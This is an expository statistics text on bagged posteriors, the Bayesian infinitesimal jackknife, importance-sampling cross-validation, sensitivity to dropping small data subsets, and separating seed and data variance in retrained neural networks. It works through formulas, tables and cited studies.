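Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, usually means averaging the predictions of models fitted to resampled datasets. The bagged posterior, or BayesBag, averages posteriors instead. Researchers first used it in the early 2000s for evolutionary trees. *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2023) develops the theory of BayesBag for parameter estimates and recommends the following procedure.

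1. Draw $m$ points with replacement from the $n$ original data points, normally with $m = n$.
2. Compute the posterior for this resample, with the usual model and prior.
3. Repeat 50 or 100 times.
4. Pool an equal number of draws from every posterior.

The covariance of the pooled draws has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{bagged}} = E\big[\text{posterior covariance}\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big[\text{posterior mean}\big],$$

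where the expectation and the outer covariance are over resamples. In large samples with $m = n$, this becomes

$$\frac{H^{-1}}{n} + \frac{H^{-1}SH^{-1}}{n}.$$

The total is never smaller than the sandwich covariance, so in large samples the bagged posterior is not overconfident about the best-fitting parameters.

In the earlier example of 100 measurements with true variance 4 and a model that assumes variance 1, bagging combines the posterior standard deviation of 0.1 with the sampling standard deviation of 0.2 to give $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.224$. The coverage of the 95% interval rises from 67% to 97%. If the true variance were 1, as the model assumes, bagging would double the posterior variance, raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.141. If the true variance were 0.25, the posterior would already be too wide, and bagging would widen it further, to 0.112.

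Bagging protects the estimate of the mean but does little for predictions here, because the model's noise variance remains wrong.

### The size of the resamples

Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, show that in large samples the bagged covariance is $(H^{-1} + H^{-1}SH^{-1})/m$, so a larger resample size $m$ gives a narrower bagged posterior. The table shows this effect for 100 measurements.

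| | Correct model: standard deviation, coverage | True variance 4: standard deviation, coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 0.100, 95.0% | 0.100, 67.3% |
| Bagged, $m = 100$ | 0.141, 99.4% | 0.224, 97.2% |
| Bagged, $m = 125$ | 0.126, 98.7% | 0.200, 95.0% |
| Bagged, $m = 200$ | 0.100, 95.0% | 0.158, 87.9% |

The best size depends on how wrong the model is, which can be estimated. If $v$ is the ordinary posterior variance and $v^*$ is the bagged variance with $m = n$, the estimate is

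$$m = \frac{v^*}{v^* - v}\,n.$$

With $v = 0.01$ and $v^* = 0.05$, this gives the correct 125. Huggins and Miller also use it to define a mismatch index, $2n/m - 1$, which is 0.6 in this example. The index is 0 when the two variances agree, as they should under a correct model, and positive values indicate an overconfident posterior.

The index is less useful with strong misspecification or small samples. When Huggins and Miller fitted a linear model to simulated data with a nonlinear relationship, they could not calculate the overall index. They treat this as a warning of severe mismatch, but it also happened with a correct likelihood and a badly chosen prior. Different parameters can also need different values of $m$, in which case Huggins and Miller suggest using the smallest.

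Increasing $m$ also weakens the prior's influence, because each posterior is computed as if the resample were $m$ genuine observations. With the Beta(50,50) prior and seven heads in ten flips, bagging with $m = 20$ moves the posterior mean from 0.518 to 0.533. This may partly explain why, in the 2019 simulations, bagging helped most when the prior was too strong.

*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020) recommends much smaller resamples for choosing between models. Suppose two wrong models fit the true distribution equally well. Their log posterior odds are roughly a sum of $n$ random terms with mean zero, so a large dataset usually gives one model a posterior probability near 1, and a new dataset may do the same for the other. If the observed sum is $Z$ standard deviations from zero, bagging with resamples of size $m$ gives the favoured model a probability of about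 $\Phi(Z\sqrt{m/n})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. For $Z = 1$, this probability is 0.84 with $m = n$ but 0.54 with $m = n/100$, which is much closer to the even split appropriate for models that fit equally well.

### Evidence that bagging helps

When no parameter value is true, it can be unclear what an interval should cover. Huggins and Miller therefore test whether analyses of independent datasets agree. If 95% intervals from two independent datasets each contain the same target with probability 0.95, they must overlap with probability at least $0.95^2 = 0.9025$, whatever the target is. In the example with true variance 4, ordinary posterior intervals overlap only 83% of the time, and with true variance 25 they overlap 42% of the time.

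A good interval must pass this test, but passing does not show that an interval is good, because a fixed interval that ignores the data would always pass.

In simulated regressions where the outcome depended on the cubes of the inputs but the model was linear, bagged intervals always met the overlap bound. Intervals from the ordinary posterior often fell below it, and did worse when the number of coefficients grew with the number of data points. Bagging improved the average log probability density of new outcomes by 0.2 to nearly 10. When the model was correct, the ordinary posterior was sometimes better, by about 0.2 or less.

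Huggins and Miller also predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 100 variables, using a Poisson regression and a prior that favours coefficients near zero. Bagging raised the average log predictive density from −5.4 to −4.3, so the probability given to the actual outcomes rose by a geometric average factor of about 2.9. Bagging also changed some conclusions. For example, the ordinary posterior for the coefficient of upper-quartile rent lay below zero, while the bagged posterior had a sharp peak at zero.

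These are large gains, but a Poisson model requires the variance to equal the mean, which is a strong assumption for crime counts. A model that allowed more variation might have given some of the same improvement directly.

Results from the 2019 experiments were more mixed. In a logistic regression with 2,400 responses nested in two levels of groups, bagging predicted better than the ordinary posterior when the group effects had correlations that the model ignored, but worse when the model was correct. Both beat four methods based on maximum likelihood, including the weighted likelihood bootstrap. On four cancer datasets, bagging changed the average log predictive density by less than 0.02 in either direction.

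### Bagging a martingale posterior

A martingale posterior comes from simulating unseen data with a predictive rule, so it can be overconfident if the rule is wrong. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (Wang, Fong and Frazier, 2026) corrects for this by changing where the simulations start.

1. Draw 50 bootstrap datasets from the original data.
2. Fit the predictive rule to each one.
3. From each fitted rule, simulate 20 long sequences of future data, and compute the parameter at the end of each sequence.
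4. Pool the 1,000 results.

An ordinary martingale posterior would start all 1,000 sequences from the original data. The bagged version needs no more simulation than this, but it requires 50 initial fits.

In a simple test, the rule predicted new points with half the correct variance. The 95% intervals for the mean contained the true mean in 77% to 86% of simulated datasets before bagging and in 97% to 99.5% after.

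A harder test used 250 data points and 200 regression coefficients, 50 of them nonzero. The model assumed constant noise, but in one version of the data the noise variance was five times larger for some inputs. Wang and colleagues started the simulations from either ridge regression or a spike-and-slab fit, whose prior pushes most coefficients close to zero. The table gives results for the nonzero coefficients.

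| Initial fit and noise | Coverage of 95% intervals: before, after | Average length: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, constant noise | 90.5%, 91.4% | 0.724, 2.772 |
| Ridge, unequal noise | 78.5%, 92.4% | 0.724, 2.844 |
| Spike-and-slab, constant noise | 83.5%, 92.7% | 0.352, 0.630 |
| Spike-and-slab, unequal noise | 70.2%, 94.7% | 0.355, 0.895 |

For ridge regression with unequal noise, bagging raised coverage from 78.5% to 92.4% but made the intervals almost four times as long. If the estimation errors were roughly normal, lengthening the original intervals by about 43% would have achieved the same coverage, although an analyst could not have known the right factor in advance. With constant noise, bagging again made the intervals almost four times as long but raised coverage by less than one percentage point.

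The large-sample theory predicts an increase of only 41% when the model is correct. The excess probably arises because a typical resample has only about 158 distinct points for estimating 200 coefficients. El Karoui and Purdom found the same weakness in the pairs bootstrap. The ridge penalty also pulls large coefficients towards zero, which helps explain why coverage stayed below 95% despite the long intervals. The bagged intervals had 100% coverage for the 150 coefficients that were truly zero.

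Wang and colleagues also bagged the exact ridge posterior, with almost identical results, so the extra length comes from bagging rather than the predictive simulation. The stronger spike-and-slab prior reduced the extra length considerably.

Bagging cannot fully correct a distribution centred in the wrong place. For the upper quartile of a skewed distribution, a quantile version of the martingale posterior had coverage between 32.5% and 44.5%, partly because its estimates were too high. Bagging raised coverage to between 81% and 92.5%, still below the nominal 95% even with 2,000 data points.

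### The objection that bagging is not Bayesian

Stan's *Bayesian bootstrap and bagging* describes the bagged posterior as "not a pure Bayesian approach to updating" and notes that it would be miscalibrated if the model were correct. Anyone who accepts the likelihood principle has reason to reject bagging, because it averages over datasets that did not occur.

Bagging also makes the result depend on how the data are divided. Suppose 100 measurements with variance 1 arrive in two batches of 50, the model is correct, and the prior is flat. Bagging the first batch gives a variance of $2/50$, twice the ordinary posterior's. If that result becomes the prior for the second batch, the second batch gets twice the weight of the first. Bagging all 100 measurements together weights them equally. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data are processed in batches or together.

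Huggins and Miller use Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for updating beliefs on uncertain evidence, to defend bagging. If a smudged test result is positive with probability 0.7, the rule averages the beliefs one would hold after a positive result and after a negative result, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Similarly, someone who knew the distribution of possible datasets, but had not seen one, would average the posteriors over that distribution. The bagged posterior is such an average, with the distribution estimated from the observed data.

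The difficulty with this argument is that the analyst has seen the dataset and knows exactly what it contains. Jeffrey's rule justifies the average as a description of what analysts with different samples would believe, but it gives the analyst with this sample much less reason to adopt the average as their own belief.

The practical case for bagging is stronger. Bayes' rule is the right way to update for someone who believes the model, but few analysts fully believe theirs. The wrong-variance example shows that following the rule exactly can leave intervals too narrow no matter how much data there is. Bagging doesn't require the analyst to know what is wrong with the model, and it keeps the prior and the model's treatment of group effects.

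Repairing a known fault in the model is still better than bagging, because it can also correct the predictions and avoids the extra width. Bagging is most useful when the fault is unknown or too hard to model, there are many data points per parameter, and overconfidence would do more harm than an interval about 40% too wide. Reporting both the ordinary and the bagged posterior shows readers how much of the width comes from the model and how much from resampling.

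## Estimating resampling variability from one set of posterior draws

Bootstrapping a posterior can take a hundred or more runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo. But the draws from the original run show how the posterior would respond to small changes in the data. Giving a data point more weight raises the probability of the draws that fit it better. If those draws also tend to have high values of some quantity, the quantity's posterior average rises.

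### The covariance identity

Let $q(\theta)$ be the quantity of interest, and give each data point a weight $w_i$. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the weighted posterior average is

$$E_w[q] = \frac{\int q(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,e^{-\sum_i w_i l_i(\theta)}\,d\theta}{\int p(\theta)\,e^{-\sum_i w_i l_i(\theta)}\,d\theta}.$$

Differentiating either integral with respect to $w_i$ multiplies its integrand by $-l_i(\theta)$, which is the log-likelihood of point $i$. By the quotient rule, the derivative of the ratio is the average of $q$ times this log-likelihood, minus the product of their averages. That is a covariance:

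$$\frac{\partial E_w[q]}{\partial w_i}\Big|_{w=1} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(q(\theta),\, \log p(x_i \mid \theta)\big).$$

The covariance is over the posterior with the data fixed, so estimating a point's influence on the posterior average of $q$ requires only the values of $q$ and the point's log-likelihood at each draw. The identity holds for any model with a likelihood, including a neural network with a posterior over its weights.

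In the coin example, seven heads in ten flips and a uniform prior give a Beta(8,4) posterior. The covariance between $\theta$ and $\log\theta$ under this posterior is $4/144 = 0.028$, which is the influence of one head on the posterior mean. We can check this by increasing a head's weight by a small amount $\epsilon$, which changes the mean from $8/12$ to $(8+\epsilon)/(12+\epsilon)$. The slope at $\epsilon = 0$ is also $4/144$. The influence of one tail is $-8/144 = -0.056$.

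### The Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife

Giordano and Broderick use these influences to estimate how much a posterior average would vary across datasets.

1. Draw from the posterior once, in the usual way.
2. At each draw, record $q$ and the log-likelihood of every data point.
3. For each data point, compute the covariance between these two columns of numbers. This is the influence $I_i$.
4. Subtract the average influence from each $I_i$, square the results and add them up. The square root of the total is the resampling standard error.

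The subtraction is necessary because the influences on a posterior average, unlike the influences on optimal parameters, need not sum to zero. A bootstrap resample keeps the total weight at $n$, so any part of the influence that all the points share cancels. For the coin, the result is 0.121, which is exactly the standard deviation of the posterior mean across bootstrap datasets.

In the earlier example of 100 measurements with true variance 4 and a model that assumes variance 1, the posterior for $\theta$ has variance $1/100$. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of point $i$ is $x_i\theta - \theta^2/2$, and its covariance with $\theta$ is

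$$I_i = \frac{x_i}{n} - \frac{\bar x}{n} = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{n}.$$

The squared influences add up to the variance of the data divided by $n$, which is $4/100$. The method therefore gives the correct standard error of 0.2, although the draws came from a posterior with a standard deviation of 0.1. The assumed variance does not affect the result. If the model had assumed a variance of 9, the posterior variance would have been nine times larger and the slope of each log-likelihood nine times smaller, so each influence would have been the same.

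The same cancellation works in general. In a large sample the posterior has covariance $H^{-1}/n$, and over that narrow range each data point's loss is nearly linear with slope $g_i$. The point's influence on $\theta$ is then about $-H^{-1}g_i/n$, the same as its influence on the optimal parameters, and the squares of these influences add up to the sandwich covariance. Giordano and Broderick prove that this sum and the sandwich covariance agree as $n$ grows if the model is smooth, has a fixed number of parameters and has a single best-fitting parameter value. The main difficulty in the proof is that the approximation can be poor for unusual data points, so they bound the average squared error over all the points.

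Unlike the sandwich formula, this calculation does not need the optimal parameters, which can be useless in models with group effects. In Giordano and Broderick's model of bat survival, the optimiser's estimate of the chance of seeing a bat that was present was 0.0000191, compared with a posterior mean of 0.747. Its estimate of the chance of survival was 1, and the posterior mean was 0.741.

The method has two limits even in well-behaved models. First, simulation noise in the covariances inflates the estimated variance. For a roughly normal posterior and a correct model with $d$ parameters and $M$ independent draws, the inflation is about $(d+1)/M$, or 10% for 100 parameters and 1,000 draws. Second, the method uses a linear approximation, so its error bars are symmetric. The posterior probability that the coin favours heads is 0.887, and the method gives it a standard error of about 0.17.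 Two standard errors above the estimate is 1.23, which is impossible for a probability, while the bootstrap values go as low as 0.27.

### Comparisons with the full bootstrap

Giordano and Broderick compared the method with full bootstraps on 56 regression models from a textbook by Andrew Gelman and Jennifer Hill, and in three detailed case studies. The table shows the time taken to produce the original posterior draws and the time taken to complete all the bootstrap runs. Once the posterior draws were available, the new calculation took almost no additional time.

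| Data | Original draws | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 56 textbook models, 14 datasets | 58 minutes in total | about 267 hours, 200 runs per model |
| Pilots in emergency scenarios | 6.2 seconds | 47 minutes, 200 runs |
| 181 bats over 19 surveys | 8 seconds | 1,403 seconds, 200 runs |
| 361 polls from the 2016 US election | about 27 hours | about 1,231 hours, 100 runs |

The textbook models gave 768 variances and covariances to compare. The datasets had between 40 and 3,020 exchangeable units, with a median of 240. Above the median, the two methods' results for regression coefficients differed by little more than simulation noise. Below the median, the new method was not meaningfully closer to the bootstrap than the ordinary posterior covariance was. Most of its estimates were well within 50% of the bootstrap's, but that is a loose standard, because a variance that is 50% too low makes the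 standard error 29% too low.

For the bats' average survival rate and the chance of seeing a bat, the two resampling variances were close to each other and very different from the posterior variance. They agreed less closely for how much survival varied over time, but the new method's variance was still closer to the bootstrap variance than the posterior variance was.

The pilots data were a harder case, with 13 group effects and only 40 observations. Some standard errors differed noticeably between the two methods, but both led to the same conclusion about the variation between scenarios and between groups. Giordano and Broderick acknowledge that they picked this example because its posterior and resampling variances were unusually different.

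In the election model, the two resampling variances differed by more than simulation noise for the national vote and even for Ohio, the state where they agreed best. Giordano and Broderick do not know why. One possible reason is that early polls are weak evidence about election day, so the forecast effectively depends on far fewer than 361 polls. The difference was too small to affect the conclusion that more polls of the same kind would hardly narrow the forecast.

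### Group effects that stay uncertain

The proof requires every parameter to become precisely known as the data grow, but group effects stay uncertain when the new data come from new, small groups.

Suppose researchers measure each of 100 sites once to estimate an average over all sites. The sites' true levels have variance 1 and so does the measurement noise. The model is correct, with both variances known and a flat prior on the average. A measurement with weight $w$ acts like one with noise variance $1/w$, so it counts towards the average in proportion to

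$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/w} = \frac{w}{w+1}.$$

A point's contribution is 0 if the point is dropped, $1/2$ if it has its normal weight and $2/3$ if it is doubled. Dropping a point therefore changes its contribution three times as much as doubling it does. A linear approximation around the normal weight has slope $1/4$ and predicts that dropping and doubling change the contribution by equal amounts in opposite directions.

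The linear method gives a standard error of 0.071 for the average, while bootstrapping the measurements gives about 0.112. The correct standard error for repeated measurements at the same sites is 0.1. With 10,000 sites, all three standard errors are ten times smaller. Taking more measurements per site makes the linear method more accurate. With $m$ measurements at every site, it gives $m/(m+1)$ of the correct variance, which is half for one measurement and 91% for ten.

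Giordano and Broderick's general argument uses the next term in the Taylor expansion. For points $i$ and $j$, its coefficient is

$$E\big[(q - E[q])\,(l_i - E[l_i])\,(l_j - E[l_j])\big],$$

averaged over the posterior. When all the parameters become precisely known, this shrinks like $1/n^2$, and the term is negligible. When group effects stay uncertain, the losses of points in the same group continue to vary together, and the coefficient shrinks only like $1/n$. The term then adds as much variability as the linear one. Giordano and Broderick prove this for a class of models only in a simplified case, where the posterior uses the true distribution of the data instead of the sample. They conjecture that the conclusion holds more widely. Proofs that the bootstrap is accurate often rely on the same expansion, so they suspect that the bootstrap can fail here too.

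Their simulation of counts of an animal at sites with different baseline numbers supports this. It compares both methods' estimates with the variance across 300 fresh datasets. With an average of one count per site, the linear method underestimated the variance even in large datasets, while the bootstrap was much closer but still biased. With ten counts per site, the two methods performed about equally well and the linear method's bias was small. The theory also predicts this improvement, because the size of the error depends on how uncertain the group effects are.

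### Whole groups as the unit

Estimating how a result would vary with new sites requires the influence of each site as a whole. In a model without group effects, the analyst can add up the log-likelihoods of a site's measurements before computing the covariance. With group effects, this method can greatly underestimate the standard error. For ten measurements at each of ten sites, it gives a standard error of 0.03 for the average, when the correct value is 0.33. This happens because doubling the weight of a site's measurements makes the estimate of that site's level more precise but adds little information about the average over sites. Resampling a site twice without giving the copy its own label causes the same error.

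*Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Luo and Ji, 2026) includes the log density of the group effect in the sum. Doubling a site's weight then has nearly the same effect as adding a second site with the same data, and the standard error in this example is the correct 0.33. Integrating the group effects out of the likelihood also works, but in many models that integral is too hard to compute.

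Luo and Ji tested their version on the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between groups. They simulated groups of five with more extreme values than the normal model predicts. The table gives the average standard error from each method, with the coverage of its 95% intervals in brackets.

| Groups | True standard error | Posterior | Infinitesimal jackknife | Bootstrap of whole groups |
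|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.082 | 0.056 (83%) | 0.056 (73%) | 0.055 (79%) |
| 80 | 0.075 | 0.043 (75%) | 0.052 (77%) | 0.052 (80%) |
| 120 | 0.054 | 0.036 (78%) | 0.044 (81%) | 0.042 (83%) |

The infinitesimal jackknife's variability estimates were close to the bootstrap's, but both were still too small. With 40 groups, all three methods agreed almost perfectly and were about a third too low. The coverage figures are also inflated, because Luo and Ji counted an interval as correct if it contained the average estimate across simulations, which ignores any bias in the parameter estimates.

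They also studied indirect effects, in which one variable affects another through a third. When the model was correct, the posterior, infinitesimal jackknife and bootstrap standard errors were all within 4% of the truth. With heavy-tailed data on 1,000 people, the true standard error was 0.201. The posterior standard deviation was 0.034, while the infinitesimal jackknife gave 0.098 and the bootstrap gave almost the same value. Coverage was 58% for the posterior and 94% for the infinitesimal jackknife. A standard error can be half the true value and still give good coverage if much of the true variability comes from a few datasets with extreme values. No resampling method can detect extreme values that are missing from the dataset.

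### Quantile regression

Quantile regression estimates how a chosen percentile of an outcome depends on the inputs. Bayesian versions usually use the asymmetric Laplace distribution as the likelihood because maximizing it gives the standard non-Bayesian estimate, not because the data are thought to follow it. Increasing the likelihood's scale parameter widens the posterior without moving the best fit. Like the scale of a loss-based posterior, this parameter makes the posterior's width partly arbitrary.

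The infinitesimal jackknife suits this problem well because the scale cancels from the influences, as the assumed variance did for the normal mean. Ji, Lee and Rabe-Hesketh (2024), in *Valid standard errors for Bayesian quantile regression with clustered and independent data*, varied the scale from 0.1 to 10 in simulations with 200 data points. Posterior standard deviations were up to 300% too large, while the infinitesimal jackknife's error stayed close to zero. An earlier correction based on large-sample theory gave standard errors that were more than 50% too large for some scales.

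Correct standard errors did not always lead to correct intervals. For the 10th and 90th percentiles, a scale of 5 or 10 made the posterior so skewed that its mean was a biased estimate. In one case the bias was about 0.2 and the standard error only 0.09, so the intervals were centered too far from the true value. Estimating the scale along with the other parameters largely avoided this problem.

For clustered data, Ji and colleagues add up the influences within each cluster, which is valid because their model has no group effects. Coverage was mostly near the intended 90% with 50 or more clusters, but it was too low with ten clusters, particularly for extreme percentiles. They also analysed the test scores of 5,727 Tennessee kindergarten pupils in a class-size experiment. Their intervals for the effect of small classes closely matched those from a bootstrap for clustered data with 999 resamples.

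### Reweighting the draws

Another shortcut is to reweight the posterior draws so that they follow the posterior for different data. To imitate a dataset with weights $w_i$, each draw $\theta_s$ gets the importance weight

$$\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i \mid \theta_s)^{w_i - 1}.$$

Reweighting the draws involves no linear approximation, so with enough draws it can be as accurate as desired. Dropping a point means weighting each draw by $1/p(x_i \mid \theta_s)$, and repeating it means weighting by $p(x_i \mid \theta_s)$. The infinitesimal jackknife uses the logarithms of these weights. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* develops this connection through the posterior covariances between the log-likelihoods of different points.

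The main use is leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts each data point from all the others. Doing this by refitting would take $n$ posterior computations. *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for large data* (2019) credits Gelfand with proposing importance sampling instead in 1996. With $M$ draws, the predicted density of the omitted point is

$$p(x_i \mid \text{other points}) \approx \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^M \frac{1}{p(x_i \mid \theta_s)}\right)^{-1}.$$

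The draws that fit the omitted point worst get the largest weights, and a few of them can dominate the sum. A large Pareto $\hat k$ again indicates this problem. For the coin's Beta(8,4) posterior, dropping one tails result gives weights with a true tail shape of 0.25. Dropping two gives 0.5, where the variance of the weights becomes infinite, and dropping all three gives 0.75. With all three dropped, the posterior is Beta(8,1), which is highest at $\theta = 1$, where the original posterior has almost no draws.

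When $\hat k$ exceeds 0.7, *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) recommends recomputing the posterior without the problematic points, withholding larger blocks of data and refitting, or switching to a model that is less sensitive to outliers.

Group effects also cause problems for reweighting. When each site has one measurement, dropping it removes all direct information about that site's level, so the level's posterior becomes much wider. With many sites, the tail shape of the weights equals the between-site share of the total variance. It is 0.5 when the between-site and noise variances are equal, and 0.75 when the between-site variance is three times the noise variance. Adding more sites does not lower it. *Partial pooling predicts cross-validation reliability* (2026) recommends integrating out the group effects before reweighting. This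 leaves the target predictive density unchanged, but the weights then depend only on the shared parameters, which the other sites determine well.

Reweighting is much less suitable for approximating a bootstrap resample, which changes about 63% of the data weights at once. In a correct model with $d$ parameters, a resample typically moves the posterior's centre by about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations in total. With ten parameters, 10,000 draws would have an effective sample size of about one after reweighting. The linear formula remains stable because it doesn't need draws far from the original posterior's centre.

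### Dropping a small share of the data

A standard error describes the effect of typical random changes in the data. An analyst may also want to know whether a conclusion depends on a few data points. Rerunning the analysis without each possible small subset is impossible. For a study of 16,560 households, there are more than $10^{54}$ ways to drop 0.1% of them, and *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues, 2024) estimates that all these reruns would take around $10^{48}$ years.

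Dropping a point changes a posterior average by about minus its influence. The subset of a given size whose removal would most weaken a conclusion therefore consists of the points whose influences most support that conclusion, and sorting the influences is enough to find them. A similar covariance formula gives each point's influence on the posterior standard deviation, which makes it possible to check whether a credible interval would still exclude zero without those points.

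For a normal mean with known variance and a flat prior, the error has an exact formula. If $\bar x_I$ is the average of the $k$ dropped points, the mean changes by

$$\frac{k(\bar x - \bar x_I)}{n-k},$$

while the sum of the influences predicts $k(\bar x - \bar x_I)/n$. The prediction is too small by a fraction $k/n$, so when 1% of the data go, it misses only 1% of the change.

In an experiment on small loans in Mexico, the posterior mean effect on business profit was −4.55, with a 95% interval from −16.10 to 6.99. The method predicted that dropping at most 0.1% of the households, or 16, could make the estimate positive, and that dropping about 60 others could make it clearly negative. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the posterior without the selected households and confirmed both predictions. The search took less than five seconds.

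Sound data can also be this fragile. For the mean of 16,560 normally distributed measurements, dropping the highest 1% moves the estimate by about three and a half standard errors. The standard error shrinks as the dataset grows, but the shift from dropping the highest 1% doesn't shrink with it. The check is most useful when a conclusion has to apply elsewhere, such as in another country, where a small group of unusual households might be missing.

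Large influences are also the hardest to estimate from posterior draws. In a normal model with unknown variance, a point's influence grows in proportion to its distance from the mean, but for distant points the simulation error grows with the square of that distance. Nguyen and colleagues therefore put an interval around the predicted change by resampling blocks of consecutive draws. If the interval includes the value at which the conclusion would change, they don't judge whether it would. In the loan example, the coverage of these intervals was within three percentage points of 95%. The linear prediction was less reliable in models with many group effects.

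### Comparing posterior and resampling standard errors

The comparison adds little work once the posterior draws exist.

1. Choose the quantity that the conclusion depends on, and the unit that would differ in a new dataset.
2. Save the log-likelihood of every unit at every draw. If the unit is a group with its own effect, add the log density of that effect or integrate the effect out.
3. Compute the influences and the resampling standard error, and estimate the simulation error by resampling blocks of draws.
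4. Compare the result with the posterior standard deviation.
5. Look at the data points with the largest influences, and rerun the posterior without them if they could change the conclusion.
6. If there are few units, or few observations per group effect, run some full bootstrap refits. Twenty refits give a standard error to within about 16%, which is enough to reveal that the shortcut is wrong by a factor of two.

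When the resampling standard error is clearly larger than the posterior standard deviation, the posterior is probably too narrow. The model may assume too little noise, as in the wrong-variance example, or treat dependent observations as independent. If a few points account for most of the sum of squared influences, the cause may be outliers or data errors, and those points are worth checking individually.

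A posterior standard deviation larger than the resampling standard error is often harmless. With the Beta(50,50) prior and ten flips, the posterior standard deviation is 0.047, while the resampling standard error is only 0.013 because ten flips can barely move the posterior mean. In the election model, the posterior included uncertainty about pollsters' biases, and resampling the polls held those biases fixed. But the model may also assume too much noise, or the linear method may underestimate the standard error because each group has little data. Both possibilities need checking before the gap is treated as harmless.

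Luo and Ji suggest that analysts can report the posterior standard deviation with confidence when the two numbers agree. In their own results with 40 groups, however, both numbers were a third too small. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many independent units and no small set of them dominates the influences.

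## Retrained neural networks and posteriors over their weights

The formulas for refits and influences assume that each dataset has one best set of parameters and that fitting always finds it. Neither assumption holds for a neural network. Its parameters are the weights each layer uses to sum its inputs, and many different settings of these weights can fit the training data equally well. The loss is also flat in many directions around each solution, so $H$ has no inverse.

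Training adds its own randomness. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss on a small random batch of examples. A random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the batches. Changing the seed changes the trained network even when the data stay the same, so the spread of networks retrained on resampled data reflects both the resampling and the randomness of training.

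### Different weights, same predictions

A model with two weights is enough to show the difficulty. Let $y = ab + \text{noise}$, which is a network with one weight in each of two layers and a constant input of 1. Suppose 100 measurements have mean 2 and variance 1. Every pair with $ab = 2$ fits equally well, including (1, 2), (4, 0.5) and (−1, −2). With the loss $\tfrac12(y-ab)^2$, the average Hessian at any of these pairs is

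$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is $a^2b^2 - a^2b^2 = 0$. The loss is flat in the direction where $a$ grows and $b$ shrinks by the same proportion.

In the earlier model $y = a + b + \text{noise}$, the best-fitting pairs lay on a straight line, so the average of two good solutions was also good. Here the best-fitting pairs lie on two separate curves. The pairs (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both predict 2, but their average, (0, 0), predicts 0.

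The starting weights determine which pair training finds. In gradient descent with very small steps, $a$ changes in proportion to $b$ and $b$ in proportion to $a$, so $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant. Runs that start at (1, 0) and (3, 0) both end up predicting 2, but the first ends at (1.60, 1.25) and the second at (3.07, 0.65).

The table shows how much $a$ and the prediction vary. The random starting weights come from standard normal distributions, and the posterior uses the same distributions as its prior.

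| What varies | Standard deviation of $a$ | Standard deviation of $ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 1.48 | 0 |
| Resampled data only, starting at (1, 0) | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Both | 1.48 | 0.10 |
| Nothing: exact posterior | 1.56 | 0.10 |

The spread of $a$ across random starts is almost as large as its posterior spread, but it contains very little information about the data. With 10,000 measurements instead of 100, the standard deviation of the prediction would fall to 0.01, while the spread of $a$ across random starts would stay the same. More widely scattered starting weights would increase that spread without changing the fit. Comparing retrained networks with a posterior is therefore more informative when done on predictions than on weights.

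Two networks that now make the same predictions can still respond differently to further training, because their weights differ. When training continues on a new measurement, the first small step changes the prediction in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 5 at (1, 2) and 16.25 at (4, 0.5).

### Separating seed variation from data variation

In the two-weight model, the seed has no effect on predictions. In larger networks, solutions that agree on the training data can disagree on new inputs, so the seed affects predictions too. For any prediction $f$, the total variance splits into two parts:

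$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = E_{\text{data}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{seed}}(f)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{data}}\big[E_{\text{seed}}(f)\big].$$

The first part is the average variance between networks trained on the same data. The second is the variance across datasets of the prediction averaged over seeds. Estimating both requires training several networks on each resample.

1. Draw $B$ bootstrap datasets.
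2. Train $K$ networks on each, with a different seed every time.
3. Compute the variance of the predictions within each dataset, and average these variances to get the seed variance $v$.
4. Compute the variance of the $B$ dataset averages and subtract $v/K$ to get the data variance.

Suppose the seed variance is 0.04 and the data variance is 0.01. Training one network per resample gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05} = 0.22$, more than twice the 0.10 that comes from the data. Averaging five networks per resample reduces the variance to $0.01 + 0.04/5 = 0.018$, so the subtraction in the last step is still needed.

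Using the same seed for every resample does not solve the problem, because it only shows how much the result varies with the data under that seed, and this amount may differ under another seed.

The variance an analyst should report depends on whether the final product is a single network or an average of several. The predictions of a single published network vary with both the random seed and the training data. Averaging the predictions of 50 networks reduces the seed variance in this example to 0.0008, so almost all the remaining variation comes from the data.

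### Plain and bootstrapped ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data with different seeds, whose predictions are then averaged. A bootstrapped ensemble also gives each network its own resample. This might seem like an improvement, because a plain ensemble leaves out data variation entirely. But Wang and Holmes point to known limitations of the bootstrap and cite a 2020 workshop paper by Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran with the title *Why are bootstrapped deep ensembles not better?*

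A likely reason is that each bootstrapped network trains on only about 63% of the unique examples, while every member of a plain ensemble trains on all of them. Different seeds already make the networks disagree, so the extra variety from resampling may not make up for the weaker individual networks.

Wang and Holmes compared plain and bootstrapped ensembles in simulations where diffusion models predicted the effects of interventions. They ranked five methods by predictive accuracy on eight synthetic datasets. The plain ensemble had an average rank of 1.9 with both 100 and 1,000 data points, while the bootstrapped ensemble averaged 3.1 with 100 and 2.4 with 1,000. But the bootstrap methods generally came second for interval coverage, ahead of the plain ensemble, so resampling can improve a network's intervals even when it worsens its predictions.

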